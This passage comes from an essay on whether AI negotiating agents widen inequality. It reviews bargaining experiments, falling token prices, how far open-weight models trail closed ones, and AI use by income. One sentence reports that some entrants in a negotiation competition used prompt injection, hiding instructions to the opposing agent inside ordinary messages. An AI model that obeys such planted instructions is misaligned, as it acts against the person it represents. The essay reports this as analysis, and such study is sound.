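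Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found the same imbalance between two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and the cheaper GPT-5-mini (August 2025). When the seller used GPT-5.2, switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the surplus by 2.7 percentage points, from 37.9% to 35.2%. When the buyer used GPT-5.2, the same switch lowered the seller's share by 14.4 points, from 62.1% to 47.7%.

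This is mildly reassuring about shopping, where households are usually the buyers. But people are the sellers when they negotiate pay, and work is the most valuable thing most of them sell. None of these experiments had agents negotiate pay. It's also unclear how general the imbalance is, since buyers in Project Deal lost about as much as sellers, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price for the seller to defend.

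The Zhu experiment has other limits. The comparison in the table covers only 39 cases in which all the pairings reached a deal, so it leaves out the cost of failed negotiations. The goods included real estate, and the most expensive items probably dominate the averages. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 also differ more in capability than the free and paid agents available in 2026. However, the pattern doesn't depend only on very old models. When Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger models got better deals both as buyers and sellers.

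They also found that agents haggled less when they had more to spend. Average discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price. A wealthy person who gives her agent a generous limit might therefore overpay without knowing it. Part of the difference in discounts is automatic, though, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount, whether or not his agent haggles well.

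Poorer users face a different danger, that their agent will exceed their budget. Qwen2.5 7B did so at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and the problem was worse when the budget was low. An overdraft may hurt someone with $200 in the bank much more than a slightly high price would.

### Avoiding bad deals and dividing good ones

To tell whether better agents create value or just take it, researchers need to know how much value there was to begin with. Liang and Xu set up a deal in which they could calculate this. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer, who knows whether demand will be high or low, can resell it for $60. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The researchers ran 9,840 of these negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

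Better models created somewhat more value. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the flagships (each company's best model) achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, and the weakest tier achieved 91.0%.

The larger difference was in deals where one side lost money. Every agent was instructed to reject such deals, but they made up 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier and none among the flagships. Nearly all came from two models released in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, with rates of 36.2% and 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), which was also in the weakest tier but can reason, had a rate of 2.9%.

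This part of the gap should close as cheap agents improve, because the best any agent can do is avoid every loss-making deal. Even a weak agent could avoid most of them if another program checked the arithmetic before the agent accepted. Liang and Xu recommend this check for firms that use such models.

Stronger agents' advantage in dividing the value of a good deal may last longer. Averaged over the two roles, GPT-5.2 took 58.6% of the surplus against GPT-5-mini, which is the share the contest formula gives an agent about 1.4 times as good as its opponent. The mismatched pairs always reached agreement and created as much value as evenly matched pairs, so GPT-5.2's gain was almost entirely GPT-5-mini's loss. As a seller, GPT-5.2 gained partly by holding out, taking 0.43 more rounds on average than GPT-5-mini did.

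Between companies, the pattern was less clear. Liang and Xu had three flagships from late 2025 bargain with one another, and each took the following average shares of the surplus:

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Qwen3-Max was a good buyer and a very poor seller. Liang and Xu concluded that capability predicts which model gets the larger share among models from the same company, but not across companies, because each company's models have their own bargaining habits. For example, Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max tended to respond passively with offers a little above cost.

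Liang and Xu's conclusion about models from different companies seems too strong. All three models they tested were flagships, and each achieved between 98.2% and 99.8% of the possible surplus when bargaining with itself. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure and also took the most from the others. The results therefore show that habits matter among models of similar ability, but not that a weak model can bargain with a strong one without losing out. Liang and Xu never paired one company's flagship with another's cheap model, as might happen when a household with a free agent bargains with its insurer. Zhu and colleagues did pair models of unequal ability from different companies, and the stronger model won.

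The biggest influence on the split was a number in the instructions that set each agent's patience. Each extra round reduces an agent's payoff by 10% at a patience of 0.9 and by 60% at 0.4. When the two OpenAI models bargained, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus if only the seller was impatient, and about 26% if only the buyer was. Liang and Xu's experiment could explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that, or roughly 14% of the total variation.

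This matters for inequality because people short of money are usually the ones in a hurry, like the farmer in Krier's example who sells too cheaply because he needs cash now. A human seller may find it hard to hide this urgency, but an agent can bargain as if it were in no hurry. In one test, each round of delay cost the seller 30% of the payoff. Seven of the nine models got more for the seller when instructed to act as though delay cost only 10%.

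The trick might not work outside the experiment. The instructions gave the buyer's agent the false number as a fact, but a real buyer might doubt it. The buyer's agent also kept the same patience throughout. If every agent pretended to be patient, the advantage might disappear and deals would take longer, which would hurt people who can't wait.

### When a better model doesn't get a better deal

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, February 2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained. The benchmark covers only buyers, in nine kinds of market, including monopolies and markets where either side may lie. The MERIT score, which has a maximum of about 3, combines how much the buyer saved, how far the seller came down from the opening price, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. The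 researchers set the weights by asking people which of two negotiations they preferred.

OpenAI's models scored almost the same despite large differences in ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 1.26, GPT-4o 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini 1.24. Google's models differed more, with 1.38 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.04 for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about agents in 2026. The scoring may also have favored GPT-3.5 Turbo, because a failed negotiation counted as zero and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached a deal in 88.5% of its negotiations, compared with 83.9% for GPT-4o.

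A second test with models from late 2025 found larger differences. The table shows the buyer's average profit (the budget minus the price paid, or zero without a deal). The seller was always DeepSeek-V3.2. The ordinary instructions had the buyer's agent reason before each move. The guided instructions also gave it a formula for a good outcome and told it to keep estimating the seller's cost.

| Buyer's model | Ordinary instructions | Guided instructions |
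|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 | $30.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.40 | $24.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 | $19.60 |

With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.1 made 3.7 times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. With guided instructions, it made 1.6 times as much, and the gap shrank from $16.40 to $11.10. DeepSeek-V3.2 with guidance beat GPT-5.1 without it. So a page of text, which is free to copy, could be worth as much as a better model.

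The owner of the better model can copy the guidance too, and guidance doesn't always help the weaker model more. In the same researchers' tests of older models on single products, it raised GPT-4o's score by 0.54 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 0.26. Oh and colleagues concluded that their method makes better use of a strong model's abilities. This suggests that good instructions could widen the gap between some models while narrowing it between others.

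### How much the instructions matter

If instructions are so valuable, people who write them well might have an advantage even when everyone has the same agent. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* by having different people instruct the same model. Each participant wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents won more of that money. They could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

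Everyone had the same goal and the same facts about the car, so any differences in results came from the instructions or from chance, since a model can respond differently to the same text. Participants' characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, while a numerical summary of their instructions explained 63%. The instructions therefore mattered a lot, but most of their effect was hard to predict from participants' characteristics.

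*Agentic Interactions* (2026) introduced the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent well. It found that people varied considerably in this ability, and that outcomes were if anything more spread out than when people bargained with each other directly. The increase was probably modest. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, puts the variance 16.5% higher, which would make the standard deviation only about 8% higher.

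Differences in machine fluency would widen the income gap only if richer people were more fluent. That is plausible, because they tend to have more education and more practice with AI at work. But fluency may not closely follow existing advantages. For example, gender predicted outcomes in the experiment, but some group differences were the reverse of those in human bargaining.

Imas and colleagues report that using better models made "not much of a difference". This doesn't contradict Project Deal if the agents on both sides improved together, since neither side would then gain an edge.

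Entrants in a large international competition also relied mainly on instructions, designing and refining prompts for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that it had 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) analysed the transcripts in *Advancing AI Negotiations* and found that agents that were positive, expressed gratitude and asked questions reached more deals and got more value. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share, but the researchers associate dominance with long conversations, which more often ended without a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that people may "still need to act like a human" to succeed against an AI agent.

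Some entrants used tricks that only work on machines, such as prompt injection, where instructions to the other side's agent are hidden in an ordinary message. This kind of skill is more worrying than politeness because it can make an agent act against the person it works for. Few ordinary users are likely to have it.

In Project Deal, by contrast, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Several factors likely explain the difference.

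First, it tested only one feature of the instructions. The competition suggests that toughness can win a larger share of a deal but make the deal less likely, so these effects may roughly cancel out. Imas and colleagues measured the effect of everything in the instructions, including opening offers, limits and when to walk away.

The participants also didn't write their own instructions. Claude interviewed them and the instructions were based on their answers, so someone who was bad at writing prompts could still end up with a competent one. In the Camry experiment and the competition, people benefited from being good at writing prompts, a skill the interview made less necessary.

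The Anthropic test also measured the effect of instructions much less precisely than the effect of models. It compared the same people with Opus and with Haiku, but nobody changed their instructions between markets, so the estimate for aggression relied on comparing different people with different things to sell. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, close to the 6.6-point advantage of having Opus, but neither result was statistically significant.

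Finally, aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item. The company discounted this because those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. That adjustment was right if they had better things to sell. But an asking price is also an instruction to the agent. If aggressive sellers asked more for similar goods and got it, the adjustment removed part of the effect the company was trying to measure.

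Project Deal therefore suggests that a good interview can make up for weak machine fluency, not that instructions are unimportant. If companies build such interviews into their agents, differences in skill should matter less, and differences in what people can pay for may matter relatively more.

Interviews have limits too. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, presumably because he hadn't said anything in their short conversation to rule it out.

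### From single deals to income and wealth

All of these experiments measured prices, profits or shares of a surplus in individual deals. None followed anyone's income or wealth over time, so any estimate of the effect on inequality needs further assumptions.

In the earlier example, a household with an income of $50,000 lost $200 a year because its weak agent overpaid by 2% on a fifth of its spending. The 2% is about the most that Zhu and colleagues found for weak buyers. If the household overpaid by 12% on the same spending, as buyers with Haiku did, it would lose about $1,200, or 2.4% of its income. That would be a serious loss, but less than a third of the $4,170 the household would lose if labour's share fell by five points and total income stayed the same.

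Even these figures hold only if the household always has the weaker agent. Project Deal assigned Haiku at random, so it shows how much money people lose with a weaker agent, but not whether poor people would be the ones to have it. If rich and poor households both deal mostly with companies whose agents are better than theirs, much of the money they lose would go to the companies' owners, and the gap between rich and poor households might change little.

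The experiments also leave out most of what protects people in a real market. In the studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Liang and Xu, one buyer faces one seller, and in Liang and Xu's study both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. A real buyer with a mediocre agent could ask ten sellers for a quote. The MERIT results suggest that such alternatives help, since buyers closed fewer deals and scored lower when the seller had a monopoly. A household might therefore gain more from an agent that searches widely than from one that negotiates very well, and searching widely doesn't require a better model than the seller's.

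Having no agent could be a bigger disadvantage than having a weak one. *Choose Your Agent*, the group trading experiment, gave all 243 participants help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). That model is neither large nor expensive, but with suitable instructions it played the trading game better than people do. If the same is true of ordinary bargaining, getting a cheap agent might close more of the gap between a person and a company than upgrading from it to the best agent would.

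Companies would also adapt over several years. Shops that lose money to customers whose agents haggle well could raise their opening prices, which would hurt customers with weak agents most, or they could stop negotiating and charge everyone the same. One-off experiments can't show which response is more likely.

Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. These suppliers are sellers, and weak agents lost the most in the experiments when they were selling. A small supplier may also have no agent of its own. Researchers would learn more about inequality from small suppliers' profit margins over the next few years than from another tournament between models.

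## Will the gap between expensive and cheap agents last?

Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger agent in Project Deal, was Anthropic's best model in December 2025. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that was about as good. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 156.2, four days before Kimi K2.6 came out.

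People on small budgets can therefore expect to get today's best agents fairly soon, but they may always be a few months behind. Whether that delay puts them at a disadvantage depends on what they use an agent for.

### The price of a given level of ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

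The price of a new level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. At the initial rate, someone who waits six months pays about 12% of the original price.

Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Louis Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 list prices to benchmark scores and estimated that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models being better. The adjusted price didn't fall between January and July 2026.

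These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch's series tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance, which suits a household that needs the same kind of form filled in every year. Louis Zhu's index better describes someone who keeps buying newer models, paying about as much each year and getting more for it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the price of a given level of performance was falling quickly, but that much of the progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models.

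The average price businesses pay per token has fallen too. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform whose American customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents in September. Part of the fall came from price cuts, including an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rest came from firms switching to simpler models, so the price of any particular model may have fallen by less.

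### Why bills rise as tokens get cheaper

Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make agents cheaper to run. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that analysts at the consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while usage grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the tokens, the bill would be 2.75 times as large. The analysts think that companies upgrade to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and that agents use more tokens per request as they take on harder work.

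A customer whose bill rises may be no worse off. Checking the same phone contract should cost a household less next year. In a contest, though, both sides may respond to lower prices by running their agents for longer, and then neither saves money.

Extra tokens can also make the same model more capable. In a Lyptus Research study described by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. So two people could use the same model at the same price per token and still have agents of quite different ability if one can afford more tokens.

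Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. With three input tokens for each output token, Kimi averages $4 per million tokens and Opus $8, so a job that uses ten million tokens costs $40 with Kimi and $80 with Opus.

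| Monthly budget | Jobs at Ramp's average price | Jobs at Kimi K3.1 Pro's list price | Jobs at Claude Opus 5.5's list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (one ChatGPT Plus subscription) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $1,500 (Uber's reported cap per employee) | 221 | 38 | 19 |
| $7,200 (per employee at Ramp's top 1% of firms) | 1,059 | 180 | 90 |

Ramp's average is far below these list prices because many firms use cheaper models. Provider discounts probably lower it too, such as those on text a model has already processed. An agent rereads the same text many times, so this discount could be large. A $20 subscription isn't billed by the token, so it may cover more or fewer jobs than the table suggests.

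At Ramp's average price, $20 a month would pay for about 35 long jobs a year. That is close to the few dozen transactions a typical household might want to delegate, so the number of jobs they can buy need not limit people much if they can use a mid-range model. At Opus 5.5's list price, the same budget would pay for only three a year.

Uber's cap is 75 times the $20 subscription, and spending at Ramp's top firms is 360 times as much. But these ratios are a poor measure of bargaining power, because most of that money probably isn't spent on negotiating. Evans attributes the surge in demand in the first half of 2026 to a single use, software development. An engineer with a $1,500 allowance at work may well use the same $20 plan at home as her neighbour.

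About 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one in 18, had a paid subscription in mid-2026, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. The free plan doesn't include a Dot, so the lowest price of a Dot matters more to users on that plan than the price of the best model.

Donner's *Is Compute the New Airtime?* compares AI pricing with prepaid mobile data, which people with little money learned to use in small amounts while watching their balance. He expects many to use AI the same way. He also points out that customers of the same AI company may unknowingly get different models depending on how they pay. In Project Deal, participants with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage either.

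### How far behind cheap models are

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough computing power can offer the model, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is a useful guide to how long an ability stays exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

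Open models' lag behind closed ones grows each day until a better open model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026 and got four months, counting an open model as having caught up if the closed model wasn't significantly better. The lag was six months when it required the open model to have the higher score.

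Open models take longer to catch up on some skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model in October 2026 was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning from photographs about how to assemble furniture.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A rent dispute or an insurance claim is probably more like a private benchmark, because no developer has seen that case. Raschka's three-month figure is therefore probably too optimistic for this kind of work.

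Researchers disagree about whether open models' lag behind the frontier is shrinking. In yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaks at nearly ten months in December 2024 and falls to two to three and a half months by mid-2026. Epoch AI's average instead rose from three months to four. For cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. None of these figures suggests that the lag is about to disappear.

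A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the "3T class", meaning it has around three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

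Most people with cheap agents will use whatever the large AI companies include in their free and low-cost plans, not open models. The companies' smaller models also lag behind their best ones. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 148.7 on the ECI. That is 7.4 points below the full GPT-5.4 and slightly below GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0.

### What a constant lag means

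Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lag amounts to 3.5 points, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four weeks apart.

The real gap is probably wider. By the same arithmetic, a four-month lag would equal 4.7 points, but Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026. Much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for when a model has caught up. A stricter rule gives a lag of six months, or 7 points. Progress also comes in jumps, so the frontier can suddenly move well ahead.

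Gaps of this size affected prices in the bargaining experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 6.8 ECI points behind Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 mini was 8.1 points behind GPT-5.2. In spring 2026, a household using the best open model was about as far behind the frontier as the weaker agents in those experiments were behind the stronger ones. The comparison is rough, because the ECI doesn't measure bargaining and models from different companies behave differently.

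If cheap agents stay a few months behind expensive ones, the lag matters little for filling out forms. A poorer applicant has to wait those few months only once, until a cheap agent can handle a complicated form.

In a contest, the same lag is a disadvantage every time, because the other side always has the newer agent. The size of the disadvantage depends on the power in the contest formula, which sets how strongly a difference in quality affects the odds. Like the earlier illustration, the table assumes that the quality of the best agents doubles every year.

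| Power | Chance of winning with a 3-month lead | Chance of winning with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | 85% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | 99.9% |

If haggling over rent has a power of about 1, a tenant whose agent is three months out of date is barely worse off. A race to trade first is more like the bottom row. Large language models are too slow for the fastest trading, but a fund could use one to interpret a company's announcement a few seconds before anyone else.

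Customers can pay for more speed without getting a better model. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast for about twice the price, and OpenAI reserves its fastest version for the $500 plan. In a trading race, a fund running the open model on fast hardware might beat one running a slightly better model on slow hardware. An ordinary saver with an index fund isn't in that race, though she may lose a little whenever her fund trades against those that are.

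A constant lag in months also means a constant gap in ability only if progress keeps the same pace. If the frontier rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, a three-month lag would be a gap of 7 points instead of 3.5. Cheap agents would be improving twice as fast as before, but people who relied on them would still fall further behind in contests.

### Models that money alone can't buy

Some of the best models aren't sold to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to trusted organizations that defend important software. These organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). About five months later, an open-weight model from the Chinese company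 Zhipu AI had comparable skills.

Those five months were valuable because a vulnerability stays fixed once somebody has fixed it. A short lead could also be valuable for other one-off opportunities, such as buying land before plans for a new railway line become public. The restriction shows that a lead of a few months can be worth a lot and that a company can decide who gets it, although Anthropic had a good safety reason for it and hacking skill doesn't help with everyday tasks such as dealing with a phone bill.

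Anthropic's later Mythos models don't seem to have stayed ahead much longer. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open-weight model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lead again lasted about five months.

OpenAI first offered its Sol model as a preview to trusted partners and selected organizations. Families couldn't buy access, however rich they were. Early access like this mostly separates a few well-connected organizations from everyone else, and it affects inequality between households mainly through those organizations' owners.

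The US government can also take a model away from paying customers. Axios reported that US export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Customers at every income level lost access. Those with technical staff could presumably switch to another model more easily, and anyone running an open-weight model was unaffected.

AI companies also have unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that they may hold back their most capable ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true lag is probably longer than public comparisons show. A company that used such a model for its own research or investments would have a more capable agent than any available to its customers. The gains would go to its shareholders, so the resulting inequality would depend more on who owns the company than on who has access to agents.

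### Chips and the supply of open models

Cheap agents depend partly on a few Chinese companies continuing to give away their best models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a period of more than two months in autumn 2026 when those companies released no flagship models. Meanwhile, American companies and security agencies were acting against distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), and some observers concluded that Chinese developers couldn't keep up without it.

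Then Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. 佘 takes this as evidence that the progress didn't depend on distillation. It is some evidence, although Moonshot could have collected its training data before the new defences went up. The drop also shows how much the measured gap can depend on one company's release.

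Chips may be a more serious constraint. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Many Chinese developers had used Nvidia chips in such data centres without importing them. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

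Suppose Moonshot were the only source of good open models and each arrived two months behind the frontier. With six months between releases, the lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release, and average five. With a year between releases, it would grow to 14 months and average eight. If the frontier advanced 14 ECI points a year, the longer interval would widen the average gap from about 6 points to 9.

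Other developers would fill some of the time between releases. If all Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, people could still use Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind. So the rule might double the lag, but it wouldn't cut people off from good open models. Evans mentions a further risk that open models will be regulated, which China itself is reportedly considering and some people close to President Trump have suggested.

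### Is AI becoming a commodity?

The best evidence for commoditization comes from buyers. Ramp's figures show that the share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53% in early August 2026 to 45% in September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said companies were steering employees towards mid-tier models because those were "also really good". In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

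If firms that can afford the best model choose not to use it for most of their work, households probably lose little by doing the same. The price of the newest models would then matter mainly for a few difficult or competitive tasks. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

But the remaining 5% could include the most valuable queries. A company might use a cheap model for 95 routine emails and the best one for five negotiations. Stronger agents could still win when the most money is at stake, even if frontier models' share of usage falls.

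Prices also haven't converged as they would for a commodity. Ramp's customers paid Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens in September and OpenAI 48 cents. Anthropic had charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI all year, which suggests some buyers see a difference worth paying for. Kharazian thought Anthropic's advantage was shrinking because OpenAI was gaining share by cutting prices.

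Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that such models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies keep making their own models cheaper at any given level of capability. But open models may hold down prices even for people who never use them. OpenAI's finance chief pointed out that GPT-5.6 Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open models, which suggests that OpenAI competes with them on price.

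Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the cost of a task collapses once an open model can do it, while closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. This fits the evidence better than the view that AI will become a commodity or the view that it will remain a monopoly. Old abilities become cheap within months, and people who can pay get new ones roughly three to seven months before others do.

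Closed models' lead over open ones could grow if AI companies found a way to improve their models that competitors couldn't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one candidate, which is training models directly on user feedback that developers of open models often never see. This would favour the companies with the most users. Most of those users pay nothing, so the companies would have a reason to keep a good free version. The gap between closed and open models could then widen without widening the gap between rich and poor users.

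## Who uses agents, and who gains from them?

A good AI agent that is free can narrow the gap only if people on low incomes use it. Most surveys cover AI in general, so their results reflect chatbot use more than agent use. In these surveys, richer and better-educated Americans use AI more, though price doesn't seem to be the main reason so far.

### Chatbots are common and agents are rare

Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI rose from 45% to 62%, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Heavy use is growing faster. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. But Axios notes that the most common use is still basic information search, which doesn't involve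 delegating tasks.

In a June 2025 survey, the Census Bureau asked about a use of AI closer to what agents do, namely whether anyone in the household had used it for a task they would otherwise have hired someone to do. Only 4.5% of adults, or about 12 million people, said yes, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). The figure is probably higher now, since personal agents reached the general public only in 2026.

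About 2% of US households had a paid AI subscription, according to PNC Bank card data cited in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026). Bank of America estimated the share among its own customers at about 3%. The vast majority of subscribers in PNC's data paid $20 a month, and the average subscription lasted seven months.

These figures limit how much inequality paid agents could have caused so far. Even if all the paying households, 2% of the total, were in the richest fifth, they would make up only a tenth of it. The other nine-tenths could easily afford $20 a month but haven't subscribed. But card data miss subscriptions that employers pay for, so more people may have a capable agent at work than at home.

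### Use by income and education

The Census survey also has detailed figures by income. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) analysed the answers of 7,209 adults. The last column of the table compares each income group with the poorest after allowing for age, education, sex, race, remote work and living in a metropolitan area.

| Household income | Used AI in the past two months | Difference from the poorest group, other things equal |
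|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 39% | – |
| $25,000–$34,999 | 43% | +4 points (not significant) |
| $35,000–$49,999 | 45% | +5 points (not significant) |
| $50,000–$74,999 | 57% | +15 points |
| $75,000–$99,999 | 59% | +13 points |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 66% | +16 points |
| $150,000 or more | 76% | +21 points |

The gap between the top and bottom groups is 37 points before these adjustments and 21 points after. Both figures are probably too high, because the question counts a household as using AI if any member does. This makes larger households more likely to be counted as users, and they tend to have higher incomes.

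Education matters at least as much. Other things equal, people with a graduate degree were 26 points more likely to use AI than people who never went to college. This gap may be growing. In polls reported in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), personal use rose from 39% to 50% between April and November 2025 among people with a high school education or less, and from 59% to 78% among graduates. Each poll had only 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, so some of the increase in the gap, from 20 points to 28, could be chance.

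A widely reported 2026 analysis of a Pew survey of 10,087 adults also linked AI use to income and education. But Ford and Ford point out that the data are from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The survey's measure of use also had no category for people who never used AI. For both reasons, the analysis is poor evidence about chatbot use in 2026, and even poorer evidence about agent use.

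Richer people also use different services. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked a representative panel in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. Huxiu's *AI工具使用与收入阶层* (2026) reports that 80% of Claude's users lived in households with incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 37% of Meta AI's users and about half of all adults. People in these households were therefore about four times as likely to use Claude as other adults.

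Huxiu attributes the difference mainly to how the companies find their customers. People had to seek out Claude, whose free version had tight limits and no coding agent, whereas Meta put its assistant inside Instagram and Facebook. The Decoder connects the survey with Project Deal, where people with weaker agents got worse prices without noticing.

That connection is suggestive, but few people of any income used Claude. Among high earners, 6% used it and 37% used ChatGPT, whose users had roughly the same mix of incomes as the population. The survey also groups people by service, not plan, so someone on OpenAI's $500 plan and someone on the free version both count as ChatGPT users. It could therefore miss the differences in quality that matter most.

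Parents may pass some of the gap on to their children. In *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same*, Diliberti (2026) surveyed about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 young people aged 12 to 18. She warns that higher-income parents' encouragement could create an income gap in how much teenagers use AI for schoolwork. It is less clear whether this would help the richer teenagers, since a student who gets AI to do her homework may learn less.

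### Jobs, places and firms

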